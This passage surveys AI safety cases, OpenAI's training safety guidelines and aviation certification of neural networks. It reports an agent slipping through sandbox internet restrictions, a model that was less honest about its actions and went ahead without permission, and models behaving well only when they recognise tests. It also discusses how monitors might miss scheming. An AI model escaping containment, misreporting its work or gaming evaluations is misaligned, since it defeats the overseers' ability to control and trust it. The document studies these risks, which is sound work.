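Without proofs, developers increasingly speak of safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. It calls full safety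 cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment.

The documentation has to argue that training, containment and monitoring are each adequate. The claims below are implicit in what OpenAI asks for.

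| Claim | Evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training doesn't reward cheating | Automated and manual review of the training tasks; graders that penalise exploits | Whether sound rewards teach the intended goal |
| The model can't get out of its sandbox | Repeated attacks on the sandbox by models from recent training runs | Whether a more capable model would find a gap |
| The monitor notices misbehaviour | A high detection rate on known kinds | Kinds that nobody has seen yet |
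| Good behaviour in tests carries over to use | Tracking how often models recognise that they are being tested | Situations that no test resembles |

The evidence in every row comes from measurement or inspection, not from a theory of learning. The last column lists the kinds of questions such a theory would have to answer. Simon and colleagues describe rigorous foundations for AI safety work as a goal of learning mechanics, not yet a result.

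Containment is the only claim that wouldn't require a theory of learning, even in principle. A sandbox is ordinary software, and if it has no route to the internet, the model can't send a file there, whatever its weights are. But the sandbox has to be built correctly. Days before the guidelines appeared, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models because an agent had got through a gap in the internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

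Much of the rest of OpenAI's guidelines concerns who makes decisions. According to 卜淑情's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another staff member must look for flaws in the argument and write a dissenting report, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. These rules make it more likely that someone will act on evidence of a problem, but they don't provide any more evidence.

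Measurement can change decisions about whether to release a model. In September 2026, OpenAI withheld a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more inclined to go ahead without permission. OpenAI learned this by testing a finished candidate, when its only option was to withhold it.

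Tests can also miss important failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on long tasks. During limited internal use, staff saw failures that none of the pre-deployment evaluations had caught. The company paused access, wrote new evaluations based on those failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. This was a sensible response, but each new evaluation tests for a kind of failure that had already happened.

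OpenAI therefore relies on several layers of protection. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it uses sandboxes and monitoring during training, and now trains frontier models without live internet access. As with redundant software, the layers protect much less if they tend to fail together, and a model clever enough to escape a sandbox may also be better at hiding its intentions from a monitor.

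Outside assessors are starting to check some of these claims. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but objects that they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will assess four claims: that training gave models no incentive to do this, that strong tests don't bring it out, that no model has attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

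Apollo can check the first three claims against training data, test results and logs, within the limits of what those contain. The detectability claim concerns attempts that may never have happened. Apollo could provoke some attempts and test whether monitors detect them, but it would have to assume that a real attempt would look similar. Given the findings on emergent misalignment, nobody should be confident about how behaviour carries over from one setting to another.

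## How are safety-critical networks approved without a complete theory?

Aviation is the clearest example of how regulators work without a theory of deep learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) specifically asks applicants for generalisation bounds, but admits that these are often too loose for large networks. Approval therefore depends mostly on how engineers built and tested the network, and on what the rest of the aircraft does when the network is wrong.

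### Tracing code to requirements

Engineers can't test ordinary flight software for a billion hours either. The main software standard, DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe, therefore bases the amount of checking on the worst effect a fault could have, rather than setting a failure rate. Level A is for software whose faults could have catastrophic effects, B for hazardous effects, C for major and D for minor. Engineers must meet 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D.

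Many of these objectives concern how the code relates to its purpose. Engineers write requirements, break them down into more detailed ones, and write code and tests for each. They should be able to trace every line of code back to a requirement. They also measure which parts of the code the tests run. If no test runs the branch for an intruder approaching from behind, a test or a requirement is missing, or the branch shouldn't be there.

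Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why this works badly for networks. Nobody can say which requirement an individual weight serves. Measuring coverage doesn't help, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can give 100% coverage. The runway network's program does much the same multiplications and additions for every image. If someone replaced the trained weights with random numbers, the code would be unchanged and one test would still cover all of it, but the network would be useless.

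SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a 2021 report from a joint committee of industry, regulators and universities, cites problems like these as reasons engineers can't rely on existing standards for AI.

### Learning assurance

EASA's approach is learning assurance, which means planned, systematic work to show that engineers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process, and that the resulting network meets its requirements, generalises and is robust. EASA developed the first version with Daedalean, a Swiss start-up that builds autopilots.

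Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side goes down from requirements to code, and the right side goes up through tests of larger and larger parts. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. For the runway network, the process would go roughly like this:

1. Define the operational design domain and what the network must do within it. From this, work out which images the team needs.
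2. Collect and label the images, and set aside a test set that shares no image with the training set.
3. Write down the architecture, the loss, the training method and the acceptable levels of error before training starts.
4. Train the network and record how its error changes.
5. Test the trained network, including in rare and adverse conditions such as fog.
6. Freeze the weights, convert the network for the aircraft's computer, and check that the conversion hasn't changed its behaviour.
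7. Test the complete system against the original requirements.

If the network fails at step 5, the team may have to go back to the data or the training settings. EASA warns that doing so can invalidate the test set, so the team may need a new one. EASA also does not accept networks that keep learning in use, because the evidence applies only to fixed weights.

Some of EASA's advice assumes the traditional view of overfitting. It recommends choosing a type of model complex enough to fit the data but not so complex that its results vary strongly with the training set. But double descent shows that making a network larger can sometimes reduce this variation. This conflict may not matter much in practice, because EASA also describes choosing the model with the lowest error on separate validation data, which works whether or not the traditional view is right.

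Applicants must also show that training is reproducible and stable under small changes to the data. These checks are worthwhile, but comparing average accuracy across repeated training runs can miss differences between the resulting networks. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 described earlier, for example, had almost the same test accuracy but differed on altered images.

### What objective LM-04 asks for

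Objective LM-04 of EASA's 2024 concept paper is one sentence: "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." EASA explains it with the same quantities as learning theory. The applicant chooses a measure of error, for instance the share of images in which a corner is more than two pixels off. The generalisation gap between the training error, E_in, and the expected error in operation, E_out, is

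G = |E_out − E_in|

The applicant then has to give a tolerance ε and a small probability δ for which

P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

The probability is over training sets of a fixed size. EASA doesn't say how small ε or δ must be. Its example of a bound uses the VC dimension V and the number of training examples n:

G < √[(V ln(2n/V) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

If V is a million, lowering this bound to 5% takes about 3.5 billion images. EASA concedes that for large models such as neural networks the values are "often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data", though it thinks sharper bounds may become available.

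In the meantime, EASA allows a bound calculated from a large test set, so an applicant can meet LM-04 with the held-out test bound described earlier.

This makes another objective, LM-14, partly redundant. Under it, applicants should verify the LM-04 bounds on the test set, but the check can't fail if a bound came from that same set. Using a second test set would make the check meaningful.

A larger problem with calling E_out the operational error is that the formula doesn't cover distribution shift. EASA addresses this with separate objectives that the data be complete and representative of the design domain. The guarantee about operation therefore depends on how strong the argument is that the data meet those objectives.

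EASA also commissioned MLEAP, a research project on how applicants could meet these objectives, which ran from May 2022 to May 2024 (EASA, 2024). The French testing laboratory LNE, Airbus Protect and the software company Numalis studied collision avoidance, speech recognition for air traffic control, and the detection of dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft. One of the project's three tasks was to find quantifiable guarantees of generalisation. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues still considered bounds from statistical learning theory too loose for large networks.

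### From the concept paper to a rule

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. It covers more kinds of AI, including reinforcement learning, as well as systems that operate with a remote human or none.

Christensen and colleagues report that it splits LM-04 in two. S-LM-06 requires a bound before training, and SU-LM-14 requires evidence of generalisation afterwards. The old LM-14 also becomes part of SU-LM-14, which removes the overlap between the two objectives. The split makes it clearer where theory is missing, because testing the finished network can satisfy SU-LM-14, but S-LM-06 requires a prediction, and the available theory gives only very loose ones. Whether developers can meet S-LM-06 will depend largely on how weak a prediction EASA is willing to accept.

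The concept paper is not law, but EASA can apply it to an individual project by referring to it in a Certification Review Item, which records how the agency will treat an unusual feature of a design. EASA began formal rulemaking on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposed requirements as independent of any particular technology.

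According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), EASA planned a second notice for 2026. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal and didn't mention a second notice. The paper suggests that regulators ask how an applicant has verified a model's generalisation and robustness, but doesn't give a required number or method.

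### The industry standard and the first approvals

Regulators usually recognise a standard written by an industry committee, as they did with DO-178C. The equivalent for machine learning has two names, ARP6983 at SAE International and ED-324 at EUROCAE, the European body for aviation electronics standards. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened a draft for comment in August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's annual report (2026), published that month, still listed ED-324 as under development. EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives June 2027 as the target for a report of supporting information.

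Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the first release will cover only levels C and D, because the committee hasn't agreed on guidance for A or B. EASA will also at first accept only applications with no machine-learning component at level A or B. A network can't get a lower level just because it is a small part of a larger system.

The warning system for "No Entry" signs described earlier could qualify, since a missed warning is a minor failure. A controller whose wrong advice could cause a collision probably couldn't qualify, nor could a camera system that lands the aircraft by itself. So the standard will at first exclude the uses where a network's failure is most likely to kill people.

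The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started from individual applications. Collins Aerospace proposed a small network that recommends cruising altitudes in place of a slower conventional algorithm. The network performs a level D function, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. Collins described the network, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could meet the existing rules. Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* lists runway overrun warnings as a likely first application in Europe, followed by the detection of other aircraft.

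The FAA is also concerned that the draft standard emphasises the development process over the finished network. It wants applicants to set requirements for properties of the network itself, such as its expected error, the confidence in that estimate, and how strongly its output responds to small changes in the input. The objection is reasonable because a careful process can still produce a bad network. But regulators still need evidence about the process, because no test can measure failure rates as low as aviation demands.

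### A network with a table of its mistakes

For a system like the collision-avoidance controller, it is possible to avoid the question of generalisation altogether. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, did this with Safety Nets, which combine small networks with a lookup table of every mistake they make. They used two simplified open-source systems. HCAS advises pilots to turn, and VCAS advises them to climb or descend. The method has five steps:

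1. Restrict each input to a fixed list of values. An HCAS network has 32 distances, 41 bearings and 41 relative headings, which gives 53,792 situations.
2. Train the network on all of them.
3. Run the trained network on every situation and compare its advice with the original table.
4. Wherever they differ, store the situation and the correct advice in the lookup table.
5. In flight, round the measured situation to the nearest one on the grid. Use the stored advice if there is any, and the network's advice otherwise.

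| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in all | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the lookup table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The combined system gives the right advice at every grid point, however bad the network is, because a worse network only means a larger lookup table. This guarantee doesn't depend on any theory of learning. EASA normally wants separate training and test data, but the team used the whole table for both, which is legitimate because there are no other grid points to generalise to. The gap in LM-04 is therefore zero, and Christensen and colleagues argue that this also satisfies SU-LM-14.

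They compare these sizes with the 4 GiB or more that a version of ACAS X based only on tables would need. The HCAS Safety Net is about 860 times smaller than that, and the VCAS Safety Net about 18 times smaller. The comparison is rather generous, because the 4 GiB are for a far more detailed system, whereas HCAS, for example, fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second. A plain list with one byte of advice per grid point would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, in each case less than the corresponding Safety Net. The experiment therefore shows how to guarantee correct advice, but not that the networks save memory on these two systems.

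Christensen and colleagues call their work a demonstration of the method and warn against using it to estimate the size of a real system. They estimate that the full ACAS Xu has about 1.2 billion grid points for each part of the problem, compared with 53,792 in the demonstration. If a network were right on 99.65% of the full system's points, a lookup table of its mistakes for a single part would take about 880 MB in the current format, more than the 512 MB of memory in a recent flight computer. They estimate that a compact format would shrink the table more than tenfold.

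The guarantee also covers only the grid points. Between them, a Safety Net uses the advice for the nearest point, whereas the original system interpolates between the scores at neighbouring points. If the 41 bearings are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can be off by up to 4.5 degrees, or almost 800 feet to one side for an intruder 10,000 feet away. The earlier project that divided the input space into boxes covered the space between points, but only for a small part of the problem.

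### Why this doesn't work for cameras

There are about 10^120,000 possible images with 50,000 pixels and 256 brightness levels. A team could instead try a grid of aircraft positions. With 100 values for each of three coordinates and three angles, the grid would have 10¹² views, which a computer would need about 32 years to draw at 1,000 a second. Each combination would be shown in only one kind of light and weather, and all the views would be artificial.

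A lookup table of mistakes wouldn't help much in flight anyway. A new camera image will almost never match a stored one exactly, and relying on the most similar stored image isn't safe, because the network can be right about one of two nearly identical images and wrong about the other.

Engineers therefore try to catch the network's mistakes while it is in use. A runtime monitor is a separate check on whether an output can be trusted. One kind, called out-of-distribution detection, looks for images unlike the training data. Another kind checks whether the output makes sense. The runway network's four corners give eight numbers. If engineers know the runway's size and how the camera forms images, the only unknowns are the six numbers that describe the aircraft's position and orientation, which leaves two for checking. One badly misplaced corner will usually produce a shape that the runway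 couldn't have from any position. But if the network finds the corners of a parallel runway of the same size, they form a possible shape, so the output passes the check.

Measuring how well a monitor works is harder than building one. Suppose the network makes a serious error in one image in 10,000, and the monitor has to catch 99% of these errors. To show that it does, by the 3/n rule, the team would have to see it catch about 300 independent errors without missing any, and finding that many would take about three million independent images. The team could create errors artificially, but would have to argue that these resemble real errors.

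Other aircraft systems can also help catch the network's errors. Conventional tracking software combines successive images with what is known about the aircraft's motion and can reject a sudden jump in position. Satellite navigation can reveal when the network has confused parallel runways. A separate source of position data like this is more useful than a second network trained on the same images, which would probably fail in the same conditions. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* analyses a similar combination of runtime monitoring, out-of-distribution detection and tracking for a network that detects other aircraft.

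Restricting the design domain reduces the range of conditions the network has to handle, but the aircraft has to detect when it has left the domain. It can compare its distance and descent angle with fixed limits, at least while its other instruments work. Checking for "good weather" is harder and may require another trained network.

Formal methods play a smaller part. EASA calls them promising for showing robustness but considers them limited to local evaluations for now. A pilot can also act as a safeguard, as in the cruising-altitude system, but EASA warns that simply putting a human in the loop is not enough, because people may trust a system too much or too little. In the last seconds before landing, a pilot may also lack the time to notice and correct a wrong position.

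### Cars, medical devices and the EU AI Act

For cars, the safety standard ISO 26262 covers faults such as a broken sensor or a programming error. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera system missing a pedestrian in glare. A network's mistakes are usually of the second kind. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI. It calls for safety requirements, control of the data throughout development, monitoring in use, and a structured argument that connects the evidence. As with learning assurance, much of this concerns the process, and the developer has to choose and justify suitable measures of performance. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, so no federal agency has to approve a network before a car goes on sale.

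Medical regulators can rely more on direct measurement, because they often accept much higher error rates. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a system that looks for eye disease in photographs of diabetic patients' retinas. In a trial with 900 patients, it detected about 87% of those who had the disease and correctly cleared about 90% of those who didn't. Because only about 200 patients had the disease, the true detection rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 82% to 91%. That was precise enough for a screening test, which can be worthwhile even if it misses one case in eight, because many diabetic patients would otherwise not be examined. The trial was a held-out test of one fixed system on new patients, so the regulator didn't need to know why the networks generalised. The agency also lets manufacturers agree on some later changes in advance if they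 specify how they will test them.

The EU AI Act sets broader duties. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to maintain an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. Developers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, make it resilient to errors and faults, possibly with backup systems, and guard against attacks such as adversarial examples. The Act sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't require a generalisation bound. For aircraft, these duties take effect through aviation's own rules, so NPA 2025-07 and its successors will have to define "appropriate" for a network that helps land an aircraft.

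## Which gaps in theory matter most for deployment?

Regulators approve neural networks by restricting their use and requiring tests, monitors and backup systems. Better theory could remove some of these restrictions, but researchers disagree about what to work on first. Some want tighter generalisation bounds, while others want a better account of distribution shift, training, internal mechanisms or specifications. Some engineers doubt that theory is the obstacle. One way to compare these positions is to ask which claims in a safety case would change if each gap were closed.

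### The case for each priority

Tighter generalisation bounds would be the easiest improvement to use, because safety engineers already calculate with failure rates. Kaindl and Kramer proposed putting these bounds into hazard analysis for this reason, and EASA's draft objective S-LM-06 calls for a bound before training begins. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) suggest that a rigorous theory of generalisation might also let engineers test a network in a limited domain and predict its performance in a broader one.

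The same paper gives a strong reason to start with distribution shift, although that is not its main priority. Dalrymple and colleagues say that engineers should assume the data will shift, because powerful AI changes the situations it is used in. For example, as human drivers get used to self-driving cars, they may drive more aggressively around them. A million safe miles from before that change would then be poor evidence of safety, however tight the bound on the failure rate. The system itself can also cause the shift, if it recognises when it is being tested and behaves well only then.

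Simon and colleagues put training dynamics first. They argue that explanations based on simplicity or compression still need an account of how training produces either. They also give a safety reason: governments will find it hard to regulate a technology nobody can describe clearly, and a theory could identify the relevant quantities.

In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that standard testing can't provide enough assurance for widely deployed general systems, because two networks with equal scores can compute their answers in different ways. They want a theory of how structure in the data shapes structure in the network. With such a theory, the designers of the CoinRun experiment might have foreseen that their agent could learn to run right instead of seeking the coin.

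Max Tegmark, a physicist who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, describes a method that starts from the trained network. In *Provably Safe AI*, he gives the example of an automated tool that analysed a network trained to add numbers and wrote Python code for the algorithm the network had learned. His team then used Dafny, a formal verification language, to prove that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those absent from the training data. Users could run the code instead of the network, so they wouldn't need to know how the network generalises.

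But addition has an exact specification and a short algorithm. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a skilled policy can be much more complicated than the world it acts in, just as a good chess strategy is more complicated than the rules of chess. Interpretability researchers also often assume that a network performs each task in a small part of itself. If they are wrong, an auditor could inspect that part and miss the dangerous behaviour. Simon and colleagues hope that a theory of training will let researchers test such assumptions.

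Andrew Dickson comes closest to the view that theory isn't the bottleneck. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, he notes that estimates of how often real systems fail usually come from past results rather than models. He expects self-driving cars and drones to keep getting safer, with formal verification in a supporting role.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues prioritize specifications and models of the world. Their approach, which they call guaranteed safe AI, has three parts, each of which can be weak or strong.

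| Part | What it does | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model with a proof that it correctly simplifies the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | The intuitions of human judges | A formal description of everything people might want |
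| Verifier | Shows how far the system meets the specification in the world model | Informal tests | A proof short enough for people to check |

The proofs in *Reluplex* relate a network's inputs to its outputs, while this approach also covers the effects of those outputs. For the collision-avoidance controller, the world model would contain equations of motion for both aircraft and limits on how sharply the intruder can turn. The specification might be that the aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other. The verifier would have to show either that no sequence of permitted manoeuvres and advisories breaks this rule, or that the probability of breaking it is below some limit. Neither guarantee requires understanding how the network learned or how it works inside.

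The proof about the taxiing network used a trained image generator as its world model, which is close to the weak version in the table. People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest defining a set of things a driver might do and requiring safety in every case, rather than predicting what the driver will do. This keeps the model simple, but a set that is too broad can rule out every design. For example, if the model lets a faster intruder chase our aircraft, there may be no safe advisory.

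They also plan for cases where the model is wrong. In their example of a self-driving car, a runtime monitor checks whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over and follows a smaller set of core safety rules. Engineers can also approve a system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe state.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

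Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to symbols, and no one has a complete symbolic description of the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a tool called PropCheck to prove that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail. The proof did not cover the landing or a defective transistor. According to figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

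Biology is harder still. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation also needs data about its starting state, and a map of one-millionth of a human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the same objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated* and compares the biology such proofs would need to a thousand years of progress.

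One critic of Dickson's essay replies that Dickson attacks a much broader claim than the one in the 2024 paper, which mentions DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. The critic is right about the synthesisers, because engineers could build them with a list of forbidden sequences and a proof about the machine. But the paper also proposes a system that limits the risk of harmful applications for any given sequence, and Dickson is right about that proposal, because it would need the biology he says is missing.

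Dalrymple and colleagues reply to the general objection that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe for n steps if the model is right. The system is then safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With one step per second and an ε of one in a million, this is 99.6% for an hour. To meet aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours in this way, ε would have to be about 3 in 10 trillion. Engineers couldn't establish an ε that small by testing the model, for the same reason they can't test an aircraft for a billion hours. They would need strong independent reasons to trust the model, which physics may provide for the motion of two aircraft, but not for what people do with a chatbot's advice.

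They also reply that an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans only if sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because a planner's model has to be right about only one course of events, while a verifier's has to cover all of them. An agent can also do harm without an accurate model, for example by deleting the wrong database. They are more convincing when they say that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

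For agents, writing the specification may be a bigger problem than modeling the physics. In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one reader asks how anyone could prove that a program never triggers an unknown bug in some database server on the internet. Every message the program sends might look harmless, so the specification would have to describe all the ways any other system could break.

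Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, says in the same discussion that his own aim is to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI. This makes the problem easier, because engineers only have to specify one server and prove that it withstands a defined class of attacks, rather than prove that an agent never harms any server.

### What has been built by 2026

The main attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 with David Dalrymple as director. He wanted to show that frontier AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

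The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models were improving so quickly that it no longer made sense to fund a team to develop specialised ones. Nora Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, reports in the programme's May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that £18 million moved from that work to software tools. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* adds that the agency dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. Rapid AI progress had also disproved one of its early hypotheses, that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

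The programme is now building an open-source toolkit that lets AI agents write models, specifications and proofs. A small trusted program checks the proofs, so users don't have to trust the agents that wrote them. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids. Ammann cites an earlier US programme as evidence that this can work. The US programme's verified software components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

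Work on physical systems is less advanced. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. Dickson had also objected that a buyer can't tell whether a machine matches the one described in its proof, and Ammann lists this among the problems that still need work. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

The move towards software, where exact models exist, fits what the critics predicted. But ARIA attributes it to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, so the move isn't strong evidence that modelling the physical world has failed. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but says this doesn't replace work on AI safety. A verified firewall can limit what a badly behaved agent reaches, but it doesn't correct the agent's behaviour.

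### Which sentence would change?

The table applies the test to the three systems. Each quotation is an invented sentence that engineers could add to the safety case, or support better, if the gap closed. The last row shows what they can do without new theory.

| What improves | Collision-avoidance controller | Runway camera | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds on average error become tight | No change: a computer can already compare the network with the original table at every grid point | "At most one new image in 10,000 has a misplaced corner" no longer needs a separate test set | "The agent breaks the rule in at most one task in 10,000" no longer needs separate test tasks |
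| Errors under distribution shift become predictable | No change: proofs already cover rare encounters within the stated range | "The same limit holds at airports absent from the training images" | "The same limit holds when strangers write the text that the agent reads" |
| The results of training become predictable | No change: engineers can check the finished network | "We expect the largest errors in low sun, so we tested 5,000 approaches there" | "Fine-tuning on code will not change how the agent gives advice" |
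| Internal mechanisms become understandable | No change: tools can prove the properties without an explanation | "The network finds the runway by its markings, not by nearby buildings" | "The agent has no mechanism for deceiving its monitor" |
| Specifications and world models become adequate | "The aircraft never collide, whatever the intruder does within stated limits" | "On every approach in the design domain, the network places each corner within two pixels or flags the image" | "No task leads the agent to send a confidential file outside the company" |
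| Margins and backups, without new theory | "The system treats every intruder as 500 feet closer than measured" | "The aircraft ignores the camera if satellite navigation disagrees by more than 50 metres" | "The agent's account cannot send files outside the company" |

Adequate specifications and world models would make the sentences in the fifth row possible to prove, but a verification tool might still run out of time or find a counterexample, as researchers did for the prototype controller.

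Of the five theoretical gaps, only the one about specifications and world models changes the controller's safety case. For the runway camera, distribution shift probably matters most. A large test set from the old airports can already replace a generalisation bound, but it can't show how the network performs elsewhere. A full specification would be even more valuable, but nobody knows how to write one for pictures of runways.

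For the agent, which gap matters most depends on the rule it must follow. Engineers can stop it from sending any files by withholding permission, but if its job includes sending files, they need to specify which ones it may send. Nobody can write a complete rule against broader harms such as deception, so theories of training and internal mechanisms matter more for those. Such theories could support claims about what the agent tends to do in situations that no rule mentions.

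Margins also make systems less useful. A controller that treats intruders as closer than they are will order more unnecessary turns, and an agent without permission to send files can't do some jobs. So more theory could make systems more useful, even where engineers don't need it to make them safe.

### From average behaviour to a worst-case guarantee

A unified theory of deep learning would not necessarily tell us whether a network is safe. Even if the theory that Simon and colleagues hope for predicted the runway network's average error exactly, there could still be an image on which the network is badly wrong. Such a theory would still let engineers choose the architecture and data with much less trial and error. If it also predicted which patterns the network learns late or not at all, they would know where to look for failures. An assessor might start with more confidence in the system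 and so require less testing.

A short calculation shows how far a network's average error can be from its worst-case error. Suppose the network has d inputs, each between 0 and 1, with all combinations equally likely, and let μ be its average error and E its largest. Knowing μ alone puts no useful limit on E, because the error can be large in just a tiny region of the input space. So suppose we can also prove that changing each input by at most some amount changes the error by at most L times that amount.

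The error must then stay above E/2 until some input has moved by E/(2L) from the worst point. The region where this holds includes a box with sides of at least E/(2L), provided that this length is no more than 1. The box alone contributes its volume times E/2 to the average, so

μ ≥ (E/2) · (E/(2L))ᵈ

If L is 1, an average error below 0.05^(d+1) guarantees that the largest error is below 0.1. For the controller's five inputs, that threshold is about 16 in a billion. For an image with 50,000 pixels, it is about 10^−65,000, and no test or theory could plausibly establish an average that low. The guarantee also depends on the assumption that all inputs are equally likely. If some kinds of input never occur in the data, even an average error of zero doesn't limit the error on those inputs unless L does.

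To turn a theory of average behaviour into a worst-case guarantee, engineers would therefore have to add four things:

1. A specification that defines the set of inputs and the acceptable outputs.
2. A result about the particular network they intend to use, since a theory may predict only what training typically produces.
3. A proof that covers every input in the set, for example from a verification tool.
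4. Evidence that inputs in use stay within the set, or a monitor and backup system for when they don't.

A theory of training could help prove safety guarantees if it predicted which training methods make a network easier to verify and how much those methods reduce accuracy.

Some systems do not need a worst-case guarantee. For the network that detects "No Entry" signs, a low failure rate is enough. An accurate theory of average behaviour could directly support the claim that the rate is low, if it also predicted how often errors occur together.

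### Steam engines and bridges

Simon and colleagues compare deep learning to the steam engine, which worked before thermodynamics existed and helped inspire it. They argue from this that a theory will follow, but the example also supports engineers who don't want to wait for one. Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges to argue for more theory. By their figures, about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while the modern failure rate is below 0.4% per decade. They credit deeper theoretical understanding, though better materials and inspections probably helped too.

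Testing and margins work well for boilers and bridges partly because a few measurable quantities determine whether they fail. A boiler bursts when the pressure is too high, so a safety valve protects against every cause of high pressure, including causes nobody foresaw. A bridge that can carry 100 tonnes can normally carry 50, so engineers can allow for what they don't know by designing it for several times the expected load. A neural network usually has no equivalent quantity to which engineers could apply a margin. For example, a network that detects runways may work in bright light and in dim light but fail somewhere in between.

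A neural network's safety margin against familiar problems may give no protection against unfamiliar kinds of input. Bridges can fail for the same reason. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in 1940 in a wind of about 40 miles per hour. Its designers had allowed for the steady pressure of much stronger winds, but not for the way this wind made the deck twist more and more.

Agents also receive inputs from people looking for weaknesses. Dalrymple and colleagues note that evaluators tested ChatGPT for several months before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

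The analogies fit the systems around a network better than the network itself. A limit on how much money an agent can spend works like a safety valve, because the payment system can enforce it whatever the agent does. But it protects only against harms that involve spending, and an agent can give dangerous medical advice without spending any money.
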